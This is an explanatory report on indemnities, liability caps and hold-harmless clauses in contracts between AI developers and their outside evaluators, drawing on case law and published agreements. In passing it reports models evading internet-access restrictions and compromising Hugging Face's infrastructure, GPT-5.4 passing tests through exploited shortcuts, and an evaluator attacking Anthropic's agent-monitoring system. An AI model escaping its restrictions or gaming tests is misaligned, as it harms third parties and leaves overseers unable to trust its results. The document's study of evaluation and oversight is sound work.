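# Indemnities and liability limits in contracts between AI developers and their evaluators

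## What are indemnities, liability caps and hold-harmless terms?

Evaluators are outside organisations that test an AI developer's models or audit its safety practices. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers typically give evaluators access to non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Such a contract can settle who pays if a test causes damage or the findings prove wrong, and some of its terms may make the developer pay for the evaluator's errors. That could give the evaluator less reason to be careful. Under SEC staff guidance, a financial auditor is not independent if its client indemnifies it for its own negligence (*Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, 2017). There appears to be no equivalent rule for AI evaluators.

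These terms are becoming more important because evaluators are getting closer to live systems. In March 2026, one staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe that work in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and warn that live testing can trigger false alerts or disrupt real workflows. They recommend that the parties agree in advance on legal protections, access terms and security terms.

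### The clauses

An indemnity is a promise by one party to reimburse the other for specified losses or legal claims. Here is an invented example (the other samples below are invented too):

> Developer will reimburse Evaluator for all damages, settlements and legal costs that result from third-party claims about the Testing.

Akin Gump's *What Does "Defend, Indemnify and Hold Harmless" Mean?* (2020) explains that the obligation to indemnify arises once there is an actual loss or liability. It usually covers claims by people or organisations that suffer harm but are not parties to the contract. In *Queen Villas v. TCB* (2007), a California appeal court gave the example of a visitor to a housing complex who trips over a gardener's shovel and sues the company that manages the complex. The company can then ask the homeowners' association, which promised to indemnify it, to cover the loss.

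A duty to defend obliges one party to run or fund the other's legal defence as soon as somebody makes a claim, whatever the claim's merits.

> If a third party brings a claim against Evaluator about the Testing, Developer will conduct and pay for the defence from the date of Evaluator's notice.

*Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), a Supreme Court of California case, shows the difference between a duty to indemnify and a duty to defend. Homeowners had sued a builder and its subcontractors over leaking windows and other defects. The jury found that the window manufacturer was not negligent, so the manufacturer owed nothing towards the builder's settlement with the homeowners. It still had to pay $131,274 towards the builder's legal defence, because it had separately promised to defend the builder against such suits. Parties can have this duty even if their contract doesn't mention it, because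 the default rules in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* add a duty to defend on request to any indemnity, unless the contract shows a contrary intention. Other US states have different rules.

A liability cap limits the amount that one party can recover from the other.

> Neither party's total liability to the other will exceed twice the fees that Developer paid in the previous twelve months.

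If the cap were twice the fees, the fees were $200,000, and the evaluator carelessly leaked information that was worth $5 million to the developer, the developer could recover at most $400,000. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Liability 101* (2025), a guide to technology contracts under English law, lists multiples of fees, fixed sums and the amount of a party's insurance as common ways to set a cap. Parties can also agree a higher cap for one kind of breach (the guide's example is data protection) or leave some liabilities uncapped.

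Contracts often pair a cap with an exclusion of indirect loss, which bars claims for whole types of loss, whatever their size.

> Neither party is liable to the other for indirect or consequential loss, or for lost profits or loss of goodwill.

Indirect loss is, roughly, loss that flows from special circumstances rather than from the breach in the ordinary way. Norton Rose Fulbright describe its exclusion as almost universal in technology and outsourcing contracts, and parties often also exclude lost profits and goodwill, even where those losses are direct. These additions may matter more to an evaluator than the standard exclusion, since a developer would mostly complain of lost sales and a damaged reputation after a bad report.

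A hold-harmless term is a promise not to hold the other party responsible for specified losses. Lawyers mostly use the phrase next to "indemnify", and in many US states the two mean the same thing. The court in *Queen Villas* separated them. On its reading, an indemnity lets a party demand reimbursement, while a hold-harmless term stops the other party from demanding reimbursement from it. A release goes further and gives up the claim itself. A testing contract would have to do this in advance, before anything had gone wrong:

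> Developer releases Evaluator from all claims, including claims for negligence, that arise from the Testing.

The mention of negligence matters because a general indemnity may not release a party from its own client's claims. In *Queen Villas*, a homeowners' association alleged that its management company had let a board member take about $134,000 from the association's account. The company relied on a clause in which the association agreed to indemnify it and hold it harmless. The appeal court held that the clause dealt with outsiders' claims and did not release the company from its own client's claim, which would have required clear and explicit words. The court pointed out that otherwise the company could have done no work at all and still escaped a suit for breach of contract. An evaluator that skipped half its tests and then relied on a general indemnity would be making much the same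 argument.

In a covenant not to sue, a party keeps its legal claim but promises not to bring it.

> Developer will not bring any claim against Evaluator over findings that Evaluator publishes in good faith.

A covenant not to sue can be weaker or stronger than a release. It is weaker because the claim survives and its owner can transfer it to someone else, who may then be free to sue, as IRMI's *covenant not to sue* notes. It is stronger because a party that breaks the promise has broken a contract and may owe damages. Weil's *Releases and Covenants Not to Sue* discusses a 2019 case in which the New Hampshire Supreme Court let the wrongly sued parties claim their legal costs on that basis. A release alone would normally have given them a defence but no claim for damages. A small evaluator facing a rich developer may worry more about the cost of the lawsuit than about losing it.

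### Which way an indemnity runs

Either the developer or the evaluator can indemnify the other. Suppose that during a test the model breaks into a retailer's website, and the retailer sues both companies. If the developer has indemnified the evaluator, the developer pays the evaluator's share of the costs as well as its own. If the indemnity runs the other way, the evaluator pays both shares and may owe far more than it earned from the work. Some contracts contain both indemnities, each covering different events.

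Ordinary technology contracts offer precedents for either arrangement. Software suppliers commonly indemnify customers against claims that the software infringes intellectual property, and cloud platforms may require customers to indemnify them over the data customers upload. An evaluator fits both roles, since it supplies a testing service and also uses the developer's model much as a customer would. In many contracts, bargaining power probably decides who indemnifies whom. In *Crawford*, the Supreme Court of California observed that the party receiving an indemnity is often the stronger one and may use its position to shift the cost of its own fault to the other party. This is a reason to check which party an indemnity protects before worrying that it makes an evaluator careless, since an indemnity in the developer's favour adds to the evaluator's exposure.

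### The claims an evaluator can face

The most ordinary claim is by the developer against the evaluator, for a leak or another breach of contract. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices are likely to see sensitive material, sometimes by accident, and Charnock and colleagues count this among the main objections to letting them work there.

A developer might also sue because it dislikes the report. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who reports in good faith, sets off a backlash against the developer's products and is then sued. They propose a carefully limited safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action or loss of access if they meet set conditions. Researchers without a testing contract face similar risks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats.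 A clause that protects evaluators from lawsuits over good-faith reports helps them report candidly, so it would be a mistake to condemn all protective clauses.

Claims by outsiders concern either testing harm or report error. Testing harm is damage that occurs while a test is running, such as a model attacking a real website. During OpenAI's internal testing, its models got around restrictions on their internet access and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model could escape from an outside evaluator's test in the same way. Report error is a wrong or careless finding that others rely on, such as a report that a dangerous model is safe. The harm comes later, perhaps after a hospital or an insurer has acted on the report. A victim of report error also has a harder case to make than a victim of testing harm, who can point to the test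 as the cause. Because the model did the damage, the victim of a report error must argue that a competent evaluator would have caught the problem and that a correct report would have changed what somebody did.

Finally, a regulator may act over false statements. Illinois has passed a law that prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a developer's safety framework, with an exception for good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and outsiders have no right to sue under it. The law also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, so it will matter in practice how far the ban covers an auditor's own statements.

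The table below assumes that the developer gives each protection to the evaluator.

| Claim against the evaluator | Indemnity and duty to defend | Cap or exclusion of indirect loss | Release, hold-harmless term or promise not to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, over a leak or breach of contract | Rarely; most indemnities cover only outsiders' claims | Yes | Yes, if the wording is clear |
| Developer, over an unfavourable report | Rarely, for the same reason | Yes | Yes, if the wording is clear |
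| Outsider, over testing harm | Yes; the developer reimburses the evaluator | Not against the outsider | Not against the outsider, but it can stop the developer from passing on its own bill |
| Outsider, over report error | Yes, if the indemnity covers the report as well as the test | Not against the outsider | Not against the outsider, but it can stop the developer from passing on its own bill |
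| Regulator, over false statements | Perhaps, where the law allows it | No | No |

A contract binds only the parties who sign it, so the retailer with the broken website, which never agreed to a cap, can sue for its whole loss. The contract determines how the developer and evaluator then divide the amount owed. Colorado Bar Association (2020) guidance describes the usual arrangement, in which indemnities cover outsiders' claims and limits on liability cover claims between the parties. But if the cap also applies to the developer's indemnity, the evaluator gets its money back only up to the cap and bears the rest.

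### Gatekeepers and judgment-proof evaluators

The usual justification for holding an evaluator responsible for harm done by somebody else's model is that the evaluator is a gatekeeper, a party whose approval or report others rely on and who can prevent harm by withholding it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly profit from it but might be able to stop it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are standard examples. A company that needs an auditor's signature cannot easily proceed without one, and the prospect of liability gives the auditor a reason to refuse despite the fee. The argument applies to some AI evaluators better than others. Many developers commit to outside testing only where they consider it appropriate, and an evaluator that withholds its report may not delay a release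 at all. The case for liability is stronger where a law requires the audit or where customers and insurers insist on one.

Indemnities, liability caps and hold-harmless terms matter only where some liability exists, because otherwise there is nothing to reimburse or cap. Legal costs are the exception, since a duty to defend covers the cost of defeating even a hopeless claim. It is often unsettled whether an evaluator owes outsiders a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. Even a gatekeeper's own client can face obstacles to suing. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (Shapira, 2024) criticises courts' use of the "in pari delicto" doctrine, which bars a claimant who shares in the wrongdoing and so blocks some companies' negligence and contract claims against their own advisers. Statutes may reduce the uncertainty about liability. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois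 Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the Illinois audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and a court could measure an auditor's conduct against those standards once the profession has some.

Liability also does little if the evaluator cannot pay. A party is judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to cover the damages it could be ordered to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. In Shavell's model, a party spends x on care, and p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident that causes a loss L. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)L. A party that must pay for any accident it causes, but has assets y smaller than L,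 minimises x + p(x)y instead if it is not risk-averse, and so takes too little care. Suppose an evaluator with $1 million could spend $50,000 on a safer test environment and so cut the chance of a $10 million accident from 2% to 1%. The spending would prevent $100,000 of expected harm but save the evaluator only $10,000 in expected liability, so on financial grounds it would not spend the money. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a party that takes proper care is not liable. Insurance may not solve the problem, because if Shavell's $30,000 party insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of its premium would cover losses that it would never have paid.

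Brundage and colleagues describe AI auditors as typically far less well capitalised than developers, so many evaluators could realistically be unable to pay a large claim themselves. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that young companies selling AI legal services are in a similar position, with limited funds and contracts that often limit their liability. An indemnity from a wealthy developer could therefore cover a claim that the evaluator could never pay alone, but only while the developer can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier AI companies would themselves be judgment-proof if a court held them liable for about $20 billion. Bankruptcy can also release a developer from its indemnity. Akin Gump cite a Texas bankruptcy court's ruling that a company's contractual indemnity obligations were dischargeable. If a developer's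 obligations were discharged in this way, the evaluator would have to meet the third party's claim from its own assets.

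## What do published AI testing agreements say about who pays?

No AI developer appears to have published a complete contract with an outside evaluator. The public record is mostly a few excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, developers' general terms for suppliers and customers, and two research agreements from a US government agency. Some of these documents specify who pays for certain losses, but none of the clauses discussed below requires a developer to pay for harm caused by an evaluator's testing or for errors in its reports. Evaluators' unpublished contracts may well contain such a promise, but outsiders cannot check them.

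### OpenAI's contract excerpts

The closest thing to a published testing contract is the appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which contains what the company calls illustrative excerpts from its agreements with organisations that assess models before release. The excerpts all concern confidentiality and publication.

OpenAI calls the evaluator the "Supplier" in most of this text. The evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication if the text discloses no confidential information and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and anything the evaluator produced by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the proposed publication date, so an evaluator would need special permission to publish findings about a model that OpenAI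 shelved. One excerpt lifts most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. That excerpt uses the names "Disclosing Party" and "Receiving Party", so it seems to come from a different standard contract, and evaluators may not all have the same terms.

OpenAI reviews draft reports for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which could affect who pays for errors. If OpenAI approved a report that later proved wrong, it would probably have a harder time blaming only the evaluator. A hospital that relied on the report could still blame both, since it had no part in the review.

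The definition of confidential information also includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement", so an evaluator bound by this clause can't tell the readers of its report whether OpenAI has promised to pay for its mistakes. That excerpt requires only the supplier to keep information secret, so it doesn't stop OpenAI from publishing the remaining terms. The excerpt with the two-year limit also allows disclosures required by law or court order, so a regulator with the power to demand the contract could presumably see it.

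The excerpts OpenAI published contain no indemnity, liability cap or hold-harmless term. This is weak evidence about the full contracts, because OpenAI chose the excerpts to explain its rules on confidentiality and publication, and it marked an omission in one of them. Exclusions of indirect loss are common, so the full agreements probably have some terms on liability. If they had none, who pays would depend on the general law, and an evaluator that carelessly leaked information might have to compensate the developer for its whole loss.

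OpenAI discloses that it offers all its assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as subsidised use of its models, and that some decline it. If an evaluator declines payment under a contract that caps its liability at twice the fees, the cap is zero, and the developer could recover nothing even for a careless leak. A well-drafted contract would avoid this by setting a minimum cap, but a clause copied from an ordinary supplier agreement might not.

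OpenAI also promises that payment never depends on an assessment's results. It's unclear whether this promise covers indemnities, which also have financial value to an evaluator. A developer could, for example, agree to indemnify an evaluator only for reports whose text the developer had approved. An evaluator that published without approval would then lose its indemnity, though it would still be paid its fee.

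### Terms for suppliers

OpenAI's separate security rules for suppliers, the *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), bear more directly on who pays. They apply to any supplier of goods, services or software and form part of the supplier's contract with OpenAI. They would seem to cover an evaluator that signs as a "Supplier".

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), a stricter set of rules for companies that provide professional services, require the supplier to pay OpenAI's reasonable remediation costs after a security incident. These include the cost of notifying customers, running a call centre and monitoring people's credit records. The clause doesn't mention negligence, so a supplier might have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. The duty is "subject to any liability limits in the Agreement", which suggests that at least some of OpenAI's supplier contracts cap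 liability.

OpenAI probably doesn't apply these rules unchanged to evaluators. Many of them concern contractors who work inside the systems of OpenAI's customers. One rule prevents staff on an OpenAI project from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time, unless OpenAI approves in writing. That would be awkward for an evaluator such as METR, which has tested OpenAI's models and also worked inside Anthropic. OpenAI may use different terms for evaluators or give them permission.

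If the rules did apply, the evaluator would pay the developer, which would give the evaluator another reason to protect confidential data. The rules could also make it harder for others to find out about an accident. A supplier may tell a regulator or another third party about an incident involving OpenAI's systems or confidential data only if OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. Someone harmed in such an incident might therefore not learn for some time that there was someone they could sue.

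### Terms for customers

An evaluator can also test a released model through an ordinary account, without negotiating a contract, but it is still bound by the developer's standard terms. An organisation accepts OpenAI's services agreement by clicking "I agree" or just by using the services. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* likewise govern use of its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model.

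These customer terms include indemnities from developers, but for a narrow type of claim. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company indemnifies API customers against third-party claims that their use or distribution of a model's output infringes the third party's intellectual property. Anthropic announced a similar promise that took effect in January 2024. In the announcement, quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*, the company promised to defend customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of its services, and to pay any judgments and any settlements it approved.

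An indemnity for intellectual property claims could help an evaluator if a novelist alleged that model output printed in its report infringed copyright. It would not cover a claim from a retailer whose website the evaluator's test broke, or from a hospital that relied on a mistaken safety report, because neither claim concerns intellectual property.

Evaluators may also lose this protection more easily than other customers. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply if the customer disabled the relevant safety features or failed to use them. This condition is sensible for most customers, because the filters reduce the chance of infringement, but an evaluator may need to get around a safety feature to find out whether it works. Anthropic's reference to authorised use creates a similar problem for anyone who tests a model in ways that its terms forbid. It is less clear whether OpenAI's condition applies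 when OpenAI itself supplies a version with fewer safeguards, as it has done for some outside tests of cybersecurity and biological risks, because the customer didn't remove those safeguards.

Negotiating a broader indemnity may not be enough to protect an evaluator, because OpenAI provides that its service terms prevail over any conflicting agreement about the use of its services. The evaluator would want its contract to state clearly that the broader indemnity overrides those terms.

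OpenAI's business terms also seem to limit what the parties can claim from each other. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry in an automated tracker of companies' terms, quotes a clause under which neither OpenAI nor the customer is liable for indirect or consequential damages, among other types. The tracker dates that version to May 2026, and OpenAI may have changed it since. The two sides would probably use the clause differently. An evaluator could rely on it if OpenAI sued over the wider commercial losses from a bad report, and OpenAI could rely on it if an evaluator lost a contract with someone else because OpenAI had cut off its account.

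### NIST's research agreements

The clearest indemnity is in an agreement used by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In 2023 NIST set up a consortium to develop methods for measuring and testing AI, and by NIST's count more than 280 organisations took part. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, the usual contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation.

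Article 7.2 of the 2023 agreement has two parts, both requiring the member to indemnify the government. The first has an exception for wrongful acts and gross negligence (an extreme lack of care), but not for ordinary carelessness. The second covers losses from the member's own use of the results and has no exceptions.

The difference could matter to an evaluator that joined the consortium. Suppose NIST staff made a gross error in a test method, the evaluator used the method to declare a model safe, and a hospital that relied on the finding sued both the evaluator and the government. The evaluator would face the hospital's claim. Read literally, the second part would also require it to reimburse the government for any loss, even though the error began with NIST. The hospital might struggle to hold the government liable in the first place.

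The consortium agreement protects a government agency at the expense of its research partners, some of which are evaluators. The SEC worries about the reverse arrangement, in which a client protects its auditor. The consortium agreement is also not a contract for testing a particular company's model. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agency doesn't evaluate commercial products under the consortium.

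NIST has since revised the agreement, and it's unclear whether the new version keeps article 7.2. NIST renamed and expanded the consortium in May 2026 and required existing members to sign an amendment, and by July it had sent them drafts. New applicants can see the standard agreement only if they qualify, according to the application page that NIST updated in October. The FAQs reproduce one passage from the amended agreement, the only statement members may make in public about their participation.

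NIST took a different approach in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), where it is the evaluator. Companies let NIST's test users talk to their chatbots, and trained assessors then score the conversations. NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data* is the standard contract for this work. Neither side indemnifies the other. Clause 13 leaves NIST's responsibility for its employees' conduct, and for claims arising from the agreement, to federal law. It names three statutes:

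- The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims against the United States for harm that its employees negligently cause.
- The Federal Employees' Compensation Act covers federal workers who are injured on the job.
- The Anti-Deficiency Act restricts agencies from committing money that Congress hasn't provided.

The last of these helps to explain why NIST gives no indemnity, because an open-ended promise to reimburse a company could commit the agency to spending an unknown sum. It doesn't explain why the companies give none to NIST. Perhaps the agency thought the risk was too small to bother with. The chatbots in the pilot avoid television spoilers, plan meals or help people find their way, and they run on the companies' own servers. An agency might want more protection if it were testing whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

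The ARIA agreement leaves NIST with some risks that a private evaluator might try to pass on. The company gives no warranty that its software does not infringe other people's patents or other rights, so NIST would have no warranty to rely on if a patent holder objected to the test. NIST also stays responsible for duties it delegates to contractors. In return, it has more freedom than OpenAI's evaluators, since it can publish anonymised results and its own analysis at its discretion.

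The ARIA agreement is a poor template for testing that decides whether a company can release a system, because it describes the work as exploratory research and rules out its use for oversight or certification. A company can't present its participation as government approval, which should reduce the number of people who rely on the results and might later sue over them.

### The government's pre-release testing agreements

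NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests unreleased commercial models. It began with agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes these as memoranda of understanding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The government also renegotiated the 2024 agreements, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) referred to "updated MOUs".

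A liability clause in these agreements could matter a great deal. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers often gave it models with reduced or missing safeguards. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. The announcement does not mention who would pay if one of these models caused damage.

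The ARIA agreement suggests what CAISI's agreements might contain, since CAISI is also part of NIST and restricted by federal spending law. CAISI probably can't give developers an open-ended indemnity, and its agreements may likewise leave its own liability to federal statute. It is harder to guess whether developers indemnify CAISI, because NIST obtained an indemnity in one agreement but not in the other. Memoranda of understanding are also often not legally binding, so a promise to pay in one might have little force.

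In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked the government for information about its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, including the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The request was about the framework and not specifically about CAISI's contracts, so even a full answer might not have revealed who pays for an accident.

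### Guidance on outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has also published guidance on outside testing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes its members' practices for having assessors replicate developers' tests, review their methods and try to defeat their safeguards. It says assessors should handle data securely and maintain confidentiality agreements, but it doesn't mention indemnities, liability caps or insurance. The Forum also calls for sustainable ways to fund assessors. That funding would need to cover insurance if evaluators had to carry their own risk.

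OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also does not address liability. It recommends that evaluators report details including the claim they tested, the system and tools they used, and their checks for misleading results. An evaluator could follow all of this advice without revealing that the developer had indemnified it.

The technical advice could still matter in a dispute over payment. Many indemnities exclude gross negligence, and some exclude any negligence, so the parties may argue about what a competent evaluator would have done. OpenAI gives an example from METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes humans, and estimates the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting shortcuts,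 and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator that skipped this review would have overstated the model's ability by a factor of about two. The developer might complain that the error had delayed a release, and cite published guidance as evidence that the evaluator should have checked.

### Payment terms compared

The table lists the documents that have payment clauses and the testing agreements that readers might expect to have them. A dash means there is no published payment clause.

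| Document | Who pays | Who is protected | Exceptions and limits | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluator contract excerpts, 2025 | – | – | – | None shown |
| OpenAI's security rules for professional services, 2026 | Supplier; unclear whether this includes evaluators | OpenAI | Only reasonable remediation costs after a security incident | Any limit in the supplier's contract |
| OpenAI's service terms, 2026 | OpenAI | API customer | Only intellectual property claims over output; lost if the customer disabled or did not use safety features | None in the published indemnity clause |
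| Anthropic's customer promise, 2024, quoted by Durner | Anthropic | Customer | Only copyright claims over authorised use; settlements need approval | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI's business terms, 2026, quoted by ConductAtlas | Each party bears its own indirect loss | Both parties, against each other | Does not bind outsiders | Excludes types of loss and does not set an amount |
| NIST consortium agreement, 2023, article 7.2 | Member | US government | Gross negligence or wrongful acts, but no exception for losses from the member's use of results | None in article 7.2 |
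| NIST's ARIA agreement | No indemnity; federal law governs NIST's liability | – | Set by federal law | None in the contract |
| CAISI's agreements with developers, 2024–2026 | – | – | – | – |

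## Which of these clauses would a court enforce?

A court would probably enforce most of these clauses if the evaluator had been merely careless. The exceptions depend mainly on how bad the evaluator's conduct was, which clause it relies on and which law governs the contract. None of the clauses reduces any legal claim an outsider may have.

### One outsider's claim

Suppose a model breaks a retailer's website during a test, and a court orders the evaluator to pay the retailer $3 million. The retailer can demand the full sum even if the contract between the evaluator and the developer caps liability at $400,000, because that cap doesn't bind the retailer.

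An indemnity from the developer would leave that claim intact and reimburse the evaluator for the $3 million, or for only $400,000 if the cap also applied to the indemnity. With the cap, the retailer might collect less than it won, but only if the evaluator ran out of money.

The cap helps the evaluator more if the retailer sues the developer instead. After paying, the developer could normally seek contribution from the evaluator, which is a share of the loss that matches the evaluator's share of the fault. If the evaluator was half to blame, it would owe the developer $1.5 million without the cap and $400,000 with it.

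A cap on liability may not work against other companies that share the blame. *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), decided by New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, arose from a fire in a 42-storey Manhattan building. The owner had hired a company called Holmes to monitor the building's alarms. A Holmes dispatcher misunderstood a phone call, concluded that the owner wanted the system switched off and ignored the fire signals. The owner sued Holmes and the companies that had designed, made, installed and inspected the system for more than $7 million. The owner's contract with Holmes excused Holmes from liability for negligence, but the other companies had not agreed to that clause. The court held that they could seek contribution from Holmes even if it had been only ordinarily negligent.

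An evaluator could have the same problem if the developer sued a cloud provider over damage from a test. The provider could ask the evaluator for a share, which the evaluator's cap with the developer would not limit. The evaluator could then pay for part of the developer's own loss despite the cap. An indemnity from the developer against such claims would protect the evaluator.

The building's tenants also sued. Kaye found that Holmes owed them no duty of care, so they had no negligence claim against it, whatever the contract said. An outsider suing an evaluator could lose for the same reason.

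### Gross negligence

Holmes argued that it owed the owner at most $55.50, because another clause limited its liability to $250 or a tenth of the annual service charge, whichever was lower. Kaye held that both clauses were valid against ordinary negligence, and noted that limits on liability help keep alarm services affordable. Evaluators that charge small fees could make a similar argument. But neither clause could protect Holmes from gross negligence, which in New York means conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing" or shows reckless indifference to the rights of others. The court left a jury to decide whether the dispatcher had been confused or reckless.

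*Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc* (Ciparick, 2012) gives a better idea of where ordinary negligence ends and gross negligence begins. Burglars spent hours cutting into a bank vault and took about $590,000 in cash, plus property worth more than $900,000 from customers' safe deposit boxes. The bank's contracts with two security companies, ADT and Diebold, capped their liability at $250. The bank alleged that both companies had known for weeks or months that their equipment was malfunctioning, and had neither investigated nor told anyone at the branch. The court held that this would be gross negligence if true. It contrasted this with an earlier case, in which an alarm company was only ordinarily negligent when it installed too few detectors at a fur dealer's premises and later failed to inspect them.

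By analogy, an evaluator that designed a leaky test environment could probably still rely on its liability cap, but it might lose that protection if it saw repeated signs of a model reaching the open internet and carried on for weeks without telling the developer.

There are at least two ways to draft around the rule. Diebold's contract required the bank to insure itself against theft and to recover any loss only from its insurer. The court enforced that term and dismissed the claims against Diebold, while the contract claim against ADT went ahead for the bank's own losses. A developer could agree to insure its own systems and claim only on the policy. The parties could also set a higher cap. In a later dispute over mortgage-backed securities, reported by New York Appellate Digest, the court held that the gross negligence rule applies only to clauses that remove liability or limit it to a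 nominal sum. A cap of $400,000 might therefore be enforced even if the evaluator was grossly negligent, but the zero cap that an unpaid evaluator could end up with would not be.

New York is more lenient towards indemnities. The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corp* (1985). A construction contractor had agreed to indemnify a power company for injuries arising from the contractor's work, even injuries that the power company negligently caused. A jury found the power company grossly negligent towards an injured man, but the court still made the contractor reimburse it in full. The court reasoned that a release takes away the victim's right to recover, whereas an indemnity only changes who finally pays. It would refuse to enforce an indemnity only for harm that the protected party caused intentionally.

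In *Marolf v Rapid Response Monitoring Services Incorporated* (2018), the New York Appellate Division applied the same rule. Debbie Ann Crump, who was bleeding, set off the emergency alarm in her apartment, but nobody came and she died. Her estate sued the company that had installed the alarm and the subcontractor that monitored it. The installer had agreed to indemnify the subcontractor, and the court enforced that promise even assuming the subcontractor had been grossly negligent.

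So a court could refuse to enforce an evaluator's release after a reckless test but still enforce its indemnity. A developer in New York might have to reimburse the evaluator for the retailer's $3 million, but could still sue it for damage to the developer's own systems. If the indemnity itself excludes gross negligence, a court would still apply that exclusion. Neither *Austro* nor *Marolf* addressed whether the indemnity would make the protected company less careful.

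### Clear wording

Courts also read these clauses narrowly when a party wants protection from its own negligence. In *Gross v. Sweet*, a 1979 case about a student parachutist's waiver, a New York court required "unmistakable language" before a clause could bar a negligence claim. Courts construe indemnities strictly too, according to a New York State Bar Association outline of the case law.

Texas has had a stricter rule since *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), under which a party can be indemnified for its own negligence only if the contract expressly says so. A promise to reimburse an evaluator for "all damages" from third-party claims about the testing would not cover damages caused by the evaluator's own negligence. New York courts have sometimes accepted such broad wording between businesses. Whichever state's law applies, an evaluator would be safer with the word "negligence"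 in the clause.

### England

In English law, the main control on these clauses is the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. A business can't exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and it can do so for other negligent loss only if the term is reasonable. The same test applies when a business uses its own standard terms to limit its liability for breach of contract. There is no general rule against excluding liability for gross negligence.

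The party relying on the term has to prove to the court that it was fair and reasonable given what the parties knew, or should have known, when they made the contract. If the term limits liability to a fixed sum, the court pays particular attention to that party's resources and to whether it could have bought insurance. A small nonprofit evaluator that could not buy cover for a $50 million loss would have a good argument for a cap, especially against a developer with its own lawyers. The argument would be weaker if the evaluator had $10 million of insurance and a cap of $100,000.

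The Act has less effect on indemnities between businesses. Two Court of Appeal cases from 1987 concerned the same standard term, which made the customer responsible for the negligence of a driver supplied with a hired excavator. In *Phillips Products v Hyland*, the driver damaged the customer's own building. The term left the customer without a claim, so the court tested whether it was reasonable and decided it was not. In *Thompson v T Lohan*, the driver's negligence killed a man, and his widow recovered damages from the hire company. The court let the company recover that money from its customer because the term had not reduced the widow's rights. The reasoning is close to that in *Austro*. If an English evaluator's test damaged the developer's own servers, a court could test whether a clause making the developer bear the loss was reasonable, but it would probably enforce a clause making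 the developer pay for damage to the retailer.

An American developer and an American evaluator could not rely on choosing English law to get these protections, because the Act's main controls don't apply when the parties' choice is the only reason English law governs the contract.

### The underwriter cases

Federal courts in the US have been much less willing to enforce indemnities for underwriters, the firms that sell a company's new shares to investors and are supposed to check what the company tells them. In *Globus v. Law Research Service, Inc* (1969), a start-up that searched court decisions by computer sold shares to the public. Its offering circular promoted a contract with its computer supplier, Sperry Rand, but didn't mention that Sperry Rand had cut off some of its services over a debt or that the start-up had sued Sperry Rand. Thirteen investors won about $32,600 in compensation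 from the start-up, its president and its underwriter, Blair.

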